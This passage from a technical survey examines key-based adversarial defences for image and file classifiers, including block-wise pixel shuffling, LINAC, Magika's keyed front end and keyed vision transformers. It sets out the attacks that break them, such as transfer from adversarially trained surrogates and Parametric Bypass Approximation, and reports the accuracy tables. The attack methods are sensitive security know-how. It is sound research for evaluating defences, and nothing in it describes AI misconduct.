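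Enlarging the pictures also gives the attacker more freedom. The limit of 8/255 applies to each of 150,528 numbers instead of 3,072, and the attacker can change the 49 copies of each original pixel independently. This should help attacks from any source, so it does not explain the gap between plain and keyed sources. This extra freedom is another reason not to apply the 99.29% figure directly to models that take the small pictures.

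The result may still apply to ordinary photographs. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 4-pixel block covers the same small share of the picture as in the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and neighbouring pixels are usually similar. AprilPyone and Kiya's shuffled ImageNet model lost only 1.29 points of clean accuracy, which also suggests that the shuffle changed little of what the network learned. Attacks made on a plain ImageNet classifier may therefore also fool that model, but neither AprilPyone and Kiya nor Tanaka and colleagues tested this.

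### The designers' surrogate test

AprilPyone and Kiya ran one transfer test, reasoning that an attacker who knows the method can train a substitute model under a made-up key and generate adversarial examples on it. Against their CIFAR-10 models with M = 4, this attack succeeded in 5.07% of cases for pixel shuffling, 1.49% for bit flipping and 6.41% for FFX. They concluded that the defence resists such an attacker.

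The natural comparison for the 5.07% is the 25.84% that Tanaka and colleagues measured between two shuffling keys, since both surrogates had keys. Several differences could explain the fivefold gap. The designers kept images at their original size, so each scrambled block held 16 real pixels instead of part of one. They do not name their attack, but it was probably ordinary PGD, as in their other adaptive tests. They also measured success over images that the target classified correctly, while Tanaka and colleagues counted only images that the source classified correctly too. This last difference cannot explain much if the surrogate was about as accurate as the designers' own model, which classified 91.84% of the test images correctly.

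The 5.07% result is not evidence against the 99.29% result, because the designers did not test a plain surrogate. They assumed that an attacker who knows about the defence would copy it. Copying it takes more work than training an ordinary classifier and, in the later experiment, produced a much weaker attack. A plain surrogate was already the natural choice on mathematical grounds, because the key cancels out completely in simple models.

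Rusu and colleagues, who designed LINAC, eventually tested both their own defence and block-wise shuffling on small images. For the shuffling test, they trained a model with M = 4 on CIFAR-10 at its original size, using a much larger network (a 70-layer WideResNet) and a stronger training recipe, and it reached 97.03% clean accuracy. They then attacked it with adversarial examples made on a plain classifier. PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts reduced its accuracy to 69.17%, a loss of about 29% of its correct answers.

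| Test | Source | Picture width | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprilPyone and Kiya | shuffled, attacker's key | 32 | 5.07 |
| Rusu and colleagues, PGD | plain | 32 | about 29 |
| Tanaka and colleagues, APGD-ce | shuffled, another key | 224 | 25.84 |
| Tanaka and colleagues, APGD-ce | plain | 224 | 99.29 |

All four targets use pixel shuffling with M = 4. At both picture sizes, attacks made on the plain source do several times as much damage as those made on the keyed one. Transfer is higher with enlarged pictures for both kinds of source. The small-picture rows come from different networks and attacks, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide. The enlarged-picture rows are more trustworthy because they come from a single study.

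### Adversarially trained sources

Rusu and colleagues also used two publicly available, adversarially trained source models, one trained to resist L-infinity changes of 8/255 and the other L2 changes of length 0.5. They ran four attacks from each source against the shuffled model: AutoAttack, PGD, Square and a multi-targeted form of PGD that aims at several wrong classes. In the last row of the table, an image counts as robust only if the shuffled model classified it correctly under all four attacks. All the figures are for ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm.

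| Attack | Accuracy, plain source (%) | Accuracy, source trained for L-infinity (%) | Accuracy, source trained for L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 85.78 | 69.09 | 73.86 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 78.87 | 56.49 | 27.72 |
| PGD | 69.17 | 39.05 | 31.19 |
| Square | 69.16 | 46.25 | 42.63 |
| All four combined | 60.65 | 30.61 | 21.17 |

With the best of the three sources, the four attacks together made the shuffled model misclassify about 78% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with about 37% with the plain source. The attacker did not need to train anything, steal weights or guess a key.

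A likely reason that the adversarially trained model makes the better surrogate is that a plain network is too easy to fool. A plain network relies on many faint patterns in the image, some of them peculiar to that network, and an attack can succeed by disturbing those alone. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such patterns, so an attack has to change something more substantial, such as a shape or a contrast between larger areas, which other networks are more likely to use too. This fits what Demontis and colleagues found for strongly regularised surrogates in simpler models.

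Pixel shuffling may provide a further reason. Shuffling the pixels within a block scrambles a change that varies from pixel to pixel, but does not affect one that is uniform across the block. If attacks on adversarially trained networks produce smoother changes, more of each change will survive the shuffle. Rusu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an attacker or a defender could test it by averaging the changes within each block and measuring how much of the attack's effect remains.

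The source trained against L2 changes worked better than the other in three of the four attacks. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits changes more than three times as large, in the L2 norm, as those this source was trained to resist, so an attacker could make changes well beyond what it could withstand. The other source was trained against exactly the changes the attacker was making. But the L2 source is also a 70-layer WideResNet like the target, while the other has 106 layers, so similarity to the target could account for some of the difference.

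AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, was the weakest of the four attacks from every source model. It tests whether a given model can be fooled, and the changes it finds may not fool other models. Reporting AutoAttack alone would overstate robustness, since examples transferred from the plain source model gave a robust accuracy of 85.78% under AutoAttack but 60.65% when all four attacks counted.

Under an L2 limit of 0.5, the keyed model did better, with an accuracy of 90.41% with the plain source and 69.00% with the better robust source, again counting all four attacks. These figures are upper limits on the model's robust accuracy, because they include every image for which a damaging change exists but none of the sources produced it. Rusu and colleagues write that someone who saw only the transfer results might infer some robustness.

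### Five hundred surrogates for a file classifier

More recent evidence comes from computer files instead of images. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, an openly published neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika in 90% of cases. *TT-SEAL* (2026) also measures transfer to what it calls an encrypted model, but there the owner encrypts part of the stored weights and does not change the input.

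The defence puts a keyed step in front of a retrained network. This step cuts the input into blocks of 16 bytes and applies a single round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. The full cipher would make the network far too sensitive to harmless differences between files, and accuracy dropped markedly even as the first extra rounds were added. Like FFX encryption, and unlike shuffling, the step turns a small change in the input into a large, irregular one.

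The attacker in the test knew the method, trained 512 surrogates under different keys on similar data, and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. Even so, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed in 20% of cases. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors. This test is much more demanding than one that uses a single surrogate trained under a made-up key. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

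Nasr and colleagues also tried to reduce gradient alignment directly by retraining the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's, a method called similarity unpairing. This weakened attacks on the private model that were made using only the public one. An attacker who trained further models in the same way regained much of the lost effectiveness, so poor alignment with one surrogate is little evidence of poor alignment with another.

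All 512 surrogates in the test of the keyed defence had keys, as did the designers' single surrogate in 2020. In the image experiments, only attacks made on the plain model, which had no key, transferred almost completely. That result may not carry over to files, because a cipher round disturbs its input much more than a shuffle does, and FFX, the image transformation closest to a cipher round, also had the lowest transfer rates from a plain model. Nasr and colleagues accordingly claim only that the open-source release gives an attacker no advantage against the keyed model, and they warn that attacks made on entirely unrelated models might still transfer.

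## Independent tests that learn a substitute for the secret transformation

In a 2022 paper, Rusu and colleagues tested their shuffled model against transfer attacks, which left it with a robust accuracy of 21.17% under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 69.00% under an L2 limit of 0.5. Those attacks did not use the model's weights, although the white-box attacker in AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model has them. The paper also introduced Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), an attack that uses the weights but not the key. PBA reduced the model's robust accuracy to zero under both limits.

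### How the bypass works

The owner of a keyed model fixes the transformation and trains the network's weights to suit it. In PBA, the attacker keeps the stolen weights fixed and trains a transformation to suit them. Let f be the network, θ̂ its stolen weights and D the training data. Let h be a small differentiable function, with adjustable parameters ψ, that takes the place of the secret transformation. The attacker looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss:

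ψ* = argmin_ψ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(f_θ̂(h_ψ(x)), y) ]

Here L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss that the owner also used in training. At each step, the attacker passes a batch of plain training images through h and then the network, and compares the predictions with the known labels. The attacker backpropagates the loss through the frozen network to h and updates only ψ. This produces a bypass classifier, f(h(x)), whose parts the attacker knows and can differentiate. The attacker then runs PGD or any other attack on it and submits the altered images to the real system, which applies its own secret transformation.

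The objective does not include the secret transformation, so the attacker needs neither the key nor any transformed images. The attacker learns about the key from the weights, because the owner tuned them to images scrambled in one particular way and the loss stays high until h supplies inputs that those weights can use. Taran and colleagues relied on hiding the transformation's output to stop an attacker from training a substitute, but hiding it therefore does not protect against PBA.

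PBA doesn't have to recover the key either. Suppose the linear score again has weights (3, −1, 2, 1), and the key reverses the order of the four pixels. The true gradient with respect to the image is (1, 2, −1, 3). A substitute that reverses the pixels gives this gradient, and so does one that leaves every pixel in place and multiplies the four values by 1/3, −2, −1/2 and 3. The second substitute is very different from the key, but the bypass classifier that uses it gives every image the same score as the real system.

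For a linear model, the attacker could get the same gradient by training a plain model, so the advantage of PBA lies in deep networks. A plain surrogate has its own weights, and an attack made on it can only exploit weaknesses it shares with the target. The bypass classifier contains the target's weights, so an attack on it can also exploit fine patterns that affect only the target's output.

### Why pixel shuffling offers no resistance

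A shuffle with M = 4 applies one 48 × 48 matrix to every block, so the attacker's substitute can be a freely adjustable matrix of the same size. This matrix has only 2,304 parameters, and one setting of them reproduces the true shuffle. The number of possible keys is therefore a poor measure of the attack's difficulty. With M = 16 there are 768! possible shuffles, but the substitute would need only about 590,000 parameters. Rusu and colleagues tested only M = 4.

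AprilPyone and Kiya's swap-and-keep search also used the stolen weights, but it failed against shuffling, probably because a single correct swap often changed no predictions. In PBA, the matrix entries can take any value, so each input to the network can be a mixture of several pixels. The attacker can therefore adjust all the entries slightly at every step to lower the loss, even when no prediction changes.

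Rusu and colleagues used one linear layer without a bias term and initialized it as the identity, so at first the network received plain images. This is a useful start, since AprilPyone and Kiya's shuffled ResNet-18 models with M = 4 had classified about 27% of plain images correctly. Training the layer took 300 passes over the training data, compared with 1,000 for the classifier. Each pass takes the attacker almost as much computation as it takes the owner, because the attacker still has to backpropagate through the whole 70-layer network.

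The table gives the accuracy of the real system, with its secret shuffle in place, on images the attacker made using the bypass classifier.

| Attack | Accuracy, L-infinity 8/255 (%) | Accuracy, L2 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Square | 0.00 | 6.13 |
| All four combined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model classified about 97% of the same test images correctly before the attack. An attacker with the key could not have done more damage. The 69% that had survived the L2 transfer attacks was therefore due entirely to the attacker's missing information. The L-infinity result agrees with Tanaka and colleagues' test, which used a different network and enlarged images. In that test, an attacker with the key made the network misclassify every image it had classified correctly.

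The test may differ slightly from the original defence, because Rusu and colleagues describe the key as a permutation of the pixel positions in a block. If they moved each pixel's three colours together, there were only 16! possible keys, or about 2.1 × 10¹³. AprilPyone and Kiya's method shuffles all 48 values separately, as *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) restates. Both versions are linear within a block, so PBA applies to both, but the 0% may come from the easier one. The designers' group did not contest the result. MaungMaung and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier defence, and they propose a successor that also keeps the network's first and last layers secret.

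Rusu and colleagues did not attack bit flipping or FFX encryption. Bit flipping should be just as vulnerable, because it only reverses the sign of some values and adds a constant, which a linear layer with a bias term can do. It is less clear whether FFX is as vulnerable. No linear layer can reproduce the cipher's lookup table, but the cipher leaves half of the values unchanged, so a substitute could keep those and replace the encrypted values with constants. This would work well if the network makes little use of the encrypted values, as AprilPyone and Kiya's remark about passwords implies.

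### LINAC, step by step

Rusu and colleagues designed their own defence, LINAC (Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding), to be much harder to imitate. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the owner proceeds as follows:

1. The owner seeds a random number generator with the key, a 64-bit integer, and draws the starting weights of a small network with five hidden layers of 256 units each. Every image gets the same starting weights.
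2. The owner trains this small network on the one image. Its input is the position of a pixel, written as 20 numbers (sines and cosines of the two coordinates at five frequencies), and its output should be the colour of that pixel. Training lowers the squared error Σₚ ‖Φ(p) − x(p)‖², where x(p) is the true colour at position p and Φ(p) is the network's output.
3. Each training step uses 32 pixels, in an order that also depends on the key. The owner stops after ten passes over the 1,024 pixels, which is 320 steps, while the copy is still imperfect.
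4. The owner ignores the colours that the small network produces. For every pixel, the owner records the 256 activations of the middle hidden layer instead, and arranges them in a 32 × 32 grid.
5. The classifier receives this grid of 262,144 numbers in place of the 3,072 colour values.

The classifier is a 70-layer WideResNet trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.08% with the right key and about 30% with random keys. The key is the procedure's only source of randomness, so with a fixed key the same image always gives the same grid.

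A fixed matrix cannot reproduce LINAC's transformation, because each number in the grid depends on the colours of all the pixels, through 320 steps of training. The transformation also loses information, because ten passes are too few to capture fine detail. In some of Rusu and colleagues' examples, the picture was recognisable from just the part that the small network failed to learn.

Transforming an image takes about as much computation as running the 70-layer classifier, so the defence roughly doubles the computation needed for both training and prediction. The computation also grows with the number of pixels, and a 224×224 photograph has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Rusu and colleagues left larger images to future work.

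### Attacks on LINAC without the key

Rusu and colleagues attacked a single LINAC model in several ways, each time using the same four attacks as against pixel shuffling. They limited Square to 10,000 queries and ten restarts. Each row of the table again combines the results of all four attacks, this time across every source model in that row.

| Where the attacker computes the changes | Source models | Accuracy, L-infinity 8/255 (%) | Accuracy, L2 0.5 (%) |
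|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 1 | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| LINAC models under the attacker's own keys | 10 | 75.64 | 83.48 |
| Classifier adversarially trained for L-infinity | 1 | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Reconstruction models, attacked with BPDA | 10 | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| Classifier adversarially trained for L2 | 1 | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| All of the above | 23 | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| Bypass classifier (PBA) | 1 | 35.32 | 61.23 |

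In the second row, the attacker uses copies of the defence with other keys as surrogates. Rusu and colleagues chose the ten keys that had done best in their search of 100,000. Under the L-infinity limit, attacks made on any one surrogate left the target with about 82% accuracy, so a copy of the defence was no better a source of attacks than a plain classifier. Using all ten together lowered accuracy to 75.64%. Almost all of this drop came from Square, which uses no gradients. With the ten surrogates, Square alone left 75.91% accuracy, while PGD alone left 87.32%. The attacker knows the surrogates' keys, so gradients through LINAC seem to be of little use even when the key is known.

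The BPDA attack gets around this difficulty with a modified copy of LINAC. The attacker trains a classifier on the small network's final output, which is an approximate reconstruction of the image. Because the reconstruction looks like the original, the attacker can compute gradients as if the fitting process left the image unchanged. Under the L-infinity limit, attacks using one such surrogate left the target with between 62% and 65% accuracy, and attacks using ten left it with 51.17%.

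As with pixel shuffling, the classifier adversarially trained for L2 was the best single source for a transfer attack. Under the L-infinity limit, attacks transferred from it did nearly as much damage as PBA, so stealing the weights gained the attacker only about four percentage points. Under the L2 limit, the gain was about 11 points. Against pixel shuffling, stealing the weights raised the attack from partial to complete success.

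PBA was still the strongest attack on LINAC, and it took much less computation than attacking from 23 source models. The 35.32% accuracy it left is an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy. PGD alone left 44.05%, and combining it with the other three attacks lowered this by almost nine points, which suggests that further attacks would find more adversarial examples. The table also lists PBA and the 23 other sources separately, but an attacker could try both on every image, and fewer images would then be classified correctly.

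The L2 limit of 0.5 is the tighter of the two, which could explain the higher accuracy under it. Rusu and colleagues suggested instead that LINAC mainly hinders L2 attacks. The shuffled model showed an even larger gap in accuracy between the two limits under transfer attacks, but that gap vanished under PBA.

To check their methods, Rusu and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack on older defences that use no key. Two defences that filter images by principal component analysis kept at most 0.02% accuracy. Two that compress images as JPEGs kept at most 2.26% under the L-infinity limit and about 15% under the L2 limit. LINAC held up much better, though the attackers of the older defences knew every detail of the transformations those defences use.

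Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, and present the defence "without making any claims of robustness about our defended classifier". That caution is appropriate, because they invented both the defence and the strongest attack on it. Their attack on LINAC was unusually thorough but, unlike their attack on pixel shuffling, it was not an independent test.

### What the bypass classifier reveals

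The substitute for LINAC was a single convolutional layer that computes 256 values for each pixel from the colours of a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It has 7,168 parameters, and Rusu and colleagues trained it for 100 passes over the training data. The layer cannot come close to reproducing LINAC, but the bypass classifier still reached 95.35% accuracy on clean test images, two percentage points more than the real system. The frozen network evidently works without LINAC's particular output, and works slightly better on simple features that keep the fine detail.

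PGD then reduced the bypass classifier's accuracy to 0%. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the trained network adds no robustness of its own, and that the real system's apparent robustness comes largely from the way LINAC hinders attacks. If training on LINAC's output had made the network insensitive to small changes in general, the bypass classifier should have kept some of that insensitivity despite its new first layer.

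However, the 0% does not show how robust the complete system is, because the convolutional layer may enlarge a small change in the image before it reaches the network, whereas LINAC may shrink it. The 35.32% that survived PBA therefore has two possible explanations. LINAC may remove some adversarial changes, which would be a kind of robustness, though it would come from the transformation rather than the network. Or damaging changes may exist that the attacker can't find because the convolutional layer imitates LINAC too crudely.

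There is some evidence for each. Rusu and colleagues varied the number of passes used to fit the small network, and attacked each model with PGD examples from the classifier adversarially trained for L2. With five passes, the model had 85.74% clean accuracy and 49.01% accuracy under attack with the L-infinity limit. With 50 passes, clean accuracy rose to 95.87%, but accuracy under attack fell to 35.90%. A less exact copy of the image thus let fewer adversarial changes through. In another test, they fitted the small network for 100 passes and gave the classifier the reconstructed colours. This model had 96.91% clean accuracy and no robustness against BPDA.

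Rusu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of several classifiers around five test images. The bypass classifier's boundaries were much smoother than the real system's, and were sometimes closer to the image and sometimes farther away. Such a mismatch would cause attacks to fail even if many changes to the image could fool the real system. Five images are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

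An attack with the right key would help distinguish the two explanations, but Rusu and colleagues report none. Anyone could now run one, because they printed the model's key in their appendix and released its weights and code in a public repository called *LINAC*. An attacker with the key could use the true transformation in the forward pass and PBA's convolutional layer only for the gradient. This would be BPDA in its original form, with a learned approximation. If accuracy fell to zero, the remaining 35.32% would be due to missing information, as it was for pixel shuffling. If accuracy stayed above zero, even under a strong attack, that would not prove robustness, but it would strengthen the case for it.

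### Later attacks

The closest later experiment concerns classifiers without a key. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) also fits a small network to each image, but its classifier takes the fitted parameters as input instead of the activations. The attacker knows everything, including how the fitting starts. On MNIST digits, with perturbations limited to 8/256, PGD through the whole fitting process lowered accuracy only from 97.6% to 91.5%. When the attack used BPDA to leave the fitting out of the gradient computation, accuracy fell to 9.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 67.0% under PGD and 16.3% under BPDA.

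Shor and colleagues had suggested that fitting filters out a faint adversarial pattern because the small network learns the broad structure of an image first. The BPDA result shows that damaging changes can survive the fitting, and the researchers attribute most of the apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. The same may well be true of LINAC, which also stops its fitting early.

The BPDA results need to be replicated. Accuracy on MNIST was 9.5% under a perturbation limit of 4/256 and 7.6% under 32/256, so an eightfold increase in the limit made almost no difference. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack, left accuracy at 94.8% under a limit of 8/256. It is strange that BPDA reduced accuracy to the level of guessing while AutoAttack had so little effect. The experiments also used simple greyscale images, because classifiers of this type do not yet perform well on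 photographs.

No later attack on LINAC is known, though one may exist. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) assembled defences from 46 papers to test whether language models can break them automatically. Neither LINAC nor block-wise pixel shuffling is among them. They also note that researchers in the field rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so published attacks tend to cover many defences at once. A defence may therefore go unchallenged for years, and four years without a known break is only weak evidence that LINAC is secure.

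### If the weights stay private

PBA requires the trained weights and labelled images like those used in training. Rusu and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 training set and did not test how few images would be enough. The attacker doesn't need to query the system before submitting the adversarial examples, so limiting queries doesn't protect it. Changing the key helps only until an attacker obtains the new weights and trains another small layer.

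Keeping the weights on a protected server stops PBA, because the attacker needs them to train the substitute transformation. But hiding the weights would also stop attackers from computing the gradients of a plain model, which has no key. With the weights hidden, the key therefore adds only the extra difficulty it causes for transfer and query attacks. The transfer attacks on the shuffled model show that this added protection can be small under the L-infinity limit. An owner who installs the classifier in cars or phones cannot count on hiding the weights.

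Extraction attacks can also expose private weights by reconstructing a network's parameters from its outputs. A defence called TraintoDefend is meant to prevent this by training neurons to have similar weights. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports that a modified attack still recovers information about the protected layers, without any change to the defended networks. The paper studies extraction in general, and such attacks may be impractical on a 70-layer image classifier.

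If extraction succeeded against a model with shuffled inputs, the attacker would not need PBA. The attacker submits images before the shuffle and sees the model's answers, so the system behaves like a network whose first layer has weights W P_K, where W is the owner's first layer and P_K is the shuffle. Extraction would recover these weights, up to changes that leave the answers the same. The attacker could then compute the correct gradient with respect to the original image, because the recovered weights would already include the effect of the key.

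## Tests on vision transformers fine-tuned from public models

Many owners now build an image classifier by downloading a public network already trained on millions of pictures, often a vision transformer, and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own images. This creates two new difficulties for a keyed defence. The attacker can download the same public network, and the first layer of a vision transformer can cancel a pixel shuffle exactly.

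### How the first layer absorbs the key

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches. The common version, ViT-B/16, splits a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 768 colour values. One linear layer, the patch embedding, multiplies every patch by the same table of weights E, which has one row for each of the 768 values. The network then adds to each result a vector that encodes the patch's position in the picture. The resulting vectors, called tokens, pass through a stack of layers, which combine information from different tokens.

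Suppose the owner shuffles the values within every patch in the same secret order. If p is the patch written as a row and S is the permutation matrix, the network now receives pS. The owner can compensate by putting the rows of E in the same new order, which gives the table SᵀE. The key then cancels:

(pS)(SᵀE) = pE

For example, if a patch has only three values, (10, 200, 60), and one column of E is (2, −1, 0.5), the output is 20 − 200 + 30 = −150. If the key reorders the patch to (60, 10, 200), the owner reorders the weights to (0.5, 2, −1), and the output is still −150. Reordering the weights also works for smaller blocks that fit evenly into a patch, such as M = 4 in a 16-pixel patch, because shuffling each block is still one fixed reordering of the patch's 768 values.

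Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, used this property to key a finished model without retraining it. They fine-tuned a transformer with 16-pixel patches on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. They then used a key to shuffle the values in each patch, flip half of them and rearrange the patches. If pixel values are centred, the owner can undo each flip by reversing the sign of the matching row of E. Rearranging the patches does no harm either, because the owner reorders the position vectors to match, and the later layers get the patches' order only from those vectors.

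The keyed model's accuracy was 99.03% on images scrambled with the correct key, the same as before keying, but only 9.06% on plain images, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was also low under 100 random wrong keys, and there are about 2⁸²³⁷ possible keys. The protection looks excellent by these measures, and it may suit Kiya and colleagues, who wanted to control access to the model and hide the pictures from an untrusted provider.

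It gives no protection against adversarial examples. If V is the plain model, V′ the keyed one and t(x, K) the scrambled image, then

V′(t(x, K)) = V(x)

for every image x, including altered ones. Anything that fools the plain model fools the keyed system as well, and the gradients of the two with respect to the original image are identical. Kiya and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, but this conclusion follows from their own equation. An owner who keys a public classifier in this way is exactly as exposed as one who uses it without a key. If the owner fine-tuned the plain model privately first, any protection comes from keeping that model private, and the key adds nothing.

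As with the linear model, someone who has both sets of weights can also work out the key, here by matching the rows of the two tables, allowing for reversed signs. Matching 768 rows takes at most a few hundred thousand comparisons, however many possible keys there are.

### Why fine-tuning can give a different model

The cancellation also applies to training from scratch. If a transformer's patches consist of whole blocks and its patch embedding starts from the usual random weights, it meets all three conditions of Li and colleagues' proof. With otherwise identical training, the key then protects the owner no better than training a second plain transformer would.

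Fine-tuning starts from the public table E, whose rows are ordered for unshuffled patches. The owner could reorder the rows to match the key before fine-tuning, which would probably improve accuracy. But every training step would then correspond to a step of plain fine-tuning, and the key would cancel out again. If the owner leaves E as it is, training begins with a badly mismatched first layer and may end with a function quite different from the public model's. Any protection beyond that of ordinary retraining must come from this mismatch, and experiments are needed to measure that protection.

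### Several secret patch embeddings

MaungMaung and colleagues proposed their design with several secret patch embeddings to counter the adaptive attacks that had bypassed block-wise shuffling. They built it on ConvMixer-768/32, a public convolutional network that, like a vision transformer, first applies one linear layer to each patch. Its patches are 7 pixels wide, so they set the shuffling block size to M = 7.

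The system uses five keys, each with its own newly trained patch embedding and output layer. Training for each key took a single pass over shuffled ImageNet images and left all the layers in between frozen. When an image arrives, the system picks a key at random, shuffles the image with it, and attaches the matching embedding and output layer.

The attacker knows the method, the training data and the frozen middle of the network, but not the keys, the embeddings or the output layers. Keeping the embeddings and output layers secret is the defense against PBA, which needs the target's weights to train its substitute transformation. The designers did not test what happens if the secret weights leak.

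Without a key, the public network had 80.15% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 0.00% under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255. With one key, clean accuracy was 71.98%. AutoAttack examples made on the public network lowered this to 64.74%, and examples made on a surrogate fine-tuned under a guessed key lowered it only to 70.65%. Using five keys instead of one changed each of these three figures by less than one percentage point.

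If the new embedding had been a reordered copy of the public one, the keyed model would have kept the full 80.15% accuracy and every attack on the public network would have worked. It lost eight points, so one pass of training produced a different embedding. Longer training would probably recover some of the accuracy, but it might also bring the embedding closer to the reordered public one and make attacks transfer better. An owner should test for this first.

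MaungMaung and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the random choice of key. The attacker trained a set of embeddings under made-up keys and used EOT to average the gradient over them. Against the five-key system, this succeeded in 8.46% of cases with one made-up key, 10.93% with three and 14.77% with five. The rate was still rising at five, and an attacker could easily train more. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack, because the system may classify an unaltered image correctly under one key and wrongly under another. A success rate for unaltered images would have shown how many. MaungMaung and colleagues call for further tests with adaptive attacks.

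### Fine-tuning for ImageNet

Later in 2023, *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya) compared two ways of fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 on shuffled pictures. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 86.57 million weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the public weights and learns a small correction to some layers, here with 1.38 million adjustable weights in total.

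The intended use is in phones and cars that each carry a classifier with its own key. An attacker who takes one device apart gets full access to its classifier, but adversarial examples made on it should not work on other devices. In the tests, the attacker knows the method and has the public model and the training data, but not the target's key or fine-tuned weights.

The paper's "non-adaptive" attack runs AutoAttack on the public model. Its "adaptive" attack runs AutoAttack on a surrogate that the attacker fine-tunes under a guessed key. The adaptive attack also simulates an attack from a captured device. The accuracies below are for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε = 4/255 in the L-infinity norm.

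| Fine-tuning | M | Clean (%) | Attack made on public model (%) | Attack made under guessed key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no key | – | 85.10 | 0.00 | – |
| Full | 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
| Full | 8 | 82.62 | 78.84 | 80.68 |
| Full | 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
| LoRA | 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |

With full fine-tuning, neither attack lowered accuracy by more than five points. This supports the claim that capturing one device gives an attacker little help in fooling the others, at least if the attacker runs AutoAttack on the captured device and submits the resulting images to the others. It also shows that these models did not end up computing the same function as the public model, although all three block sizes divide the patches evenly and the first layer could have compensated for the shuffle.

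It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the key. The paper does not include the obvious baseline, a second ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on plain pictures. AutoAttack is also a weak choice for a transfer test, as Rusu and colleagues' results showed. Their attacks transferred best from an adversarially trained network. MaungMaung and colleagues list three such ImageNet networks in their comparison of accuracies, but do not report using any of them to attack the keyed models. They also do not report results for PBA, which would be the natural attack on a captured device.

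The LoRA results are much worse for the defender. With M = 16, an attack using a surrogate trained under a guessed key reduced accuracy from 79.71% to 0.73%, so anyone who captured one such device, or trained a model under a made-up key, could fool nearly all the others. The attack from the public model had left the same network with 78.96% accuracy, the highest figure in that column, so that test alone would have made the most fragile model look the safest. The fully fine-tuned models have passed tests with attacks from two kinds of source, but attacks from a third kind could reduce their accuracy just as sharply.

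MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA does not let the patch embedding fully capture the shuffle. Simple algebra supports this, because their LoRA correction can change the embedding in only 16 independent directions, whereas undoing a random shuffle of 768 values generally requires more than 700. The network must then rely on something that works much the same way under every key, which would explain why attacks carry over from one key to another. It's not obvious what that could be, since a shuffle with M = 16 leaves only the overall mix of values in each patch unchanged, and it is hard to believe that a network could classify 79.71% of ImageNet correctly from that. The result needs an independent replication and some measurement of what these networks respond to.

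There is other evidence that fine-tuning under a key does not by itself make a transformer robust. Iijima and colleagues fine-tuned one on enlarged CIFAR-10 images with M = 16. The Square attack, run on the real system with ε = 8/255, reduced its accuracy to 0.43%.

### Robustness Tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so an owner can also add a secret without scrambling the image. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) appends ten extra tokens to those from the image. The owner trains these tokens on data to repair the damage an attack does, rather than choosing them at random like a key. Voloshynovskiy had also worked on the first keyed defence, the whole-image permutation of 2018.

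Let f(x) be the features that the public model computes for image x, and let f([r, x]) be the features it computes when the tokens r are present. The owner leaves the model alone and adjusts r to maximise

cos(f([r, x]), f(x)) + cos(f([r, x_adv]), f(x))

averaged over the training images. The left-hand term asks the tokens to leave clean images undisturbed. In the other term, x_adv is an adversarial example made on the public model without the tokens, and the tokens should bring its features back to those of the clean image. Training takes fewer than 200 steps with eight images each, so 1,600 pictures are enough.

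Pulfer and colleagues tested the method mainly on DINOv2, a family of public vision transformers whose features can be used for many tasks. They trained a linear classifier on the features and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

| DINOv2 size | Clean, no tokens (%) | Clean, with tokens (%) | PGD, no tokens (%) | PGD, with tokens (%) | AutoAttack, with tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 29.5 |
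| Base | 83.4 | 83.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Large | 85.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 | 62.9 | 60.1 |
| Giant | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.3 | 63.1 | – |

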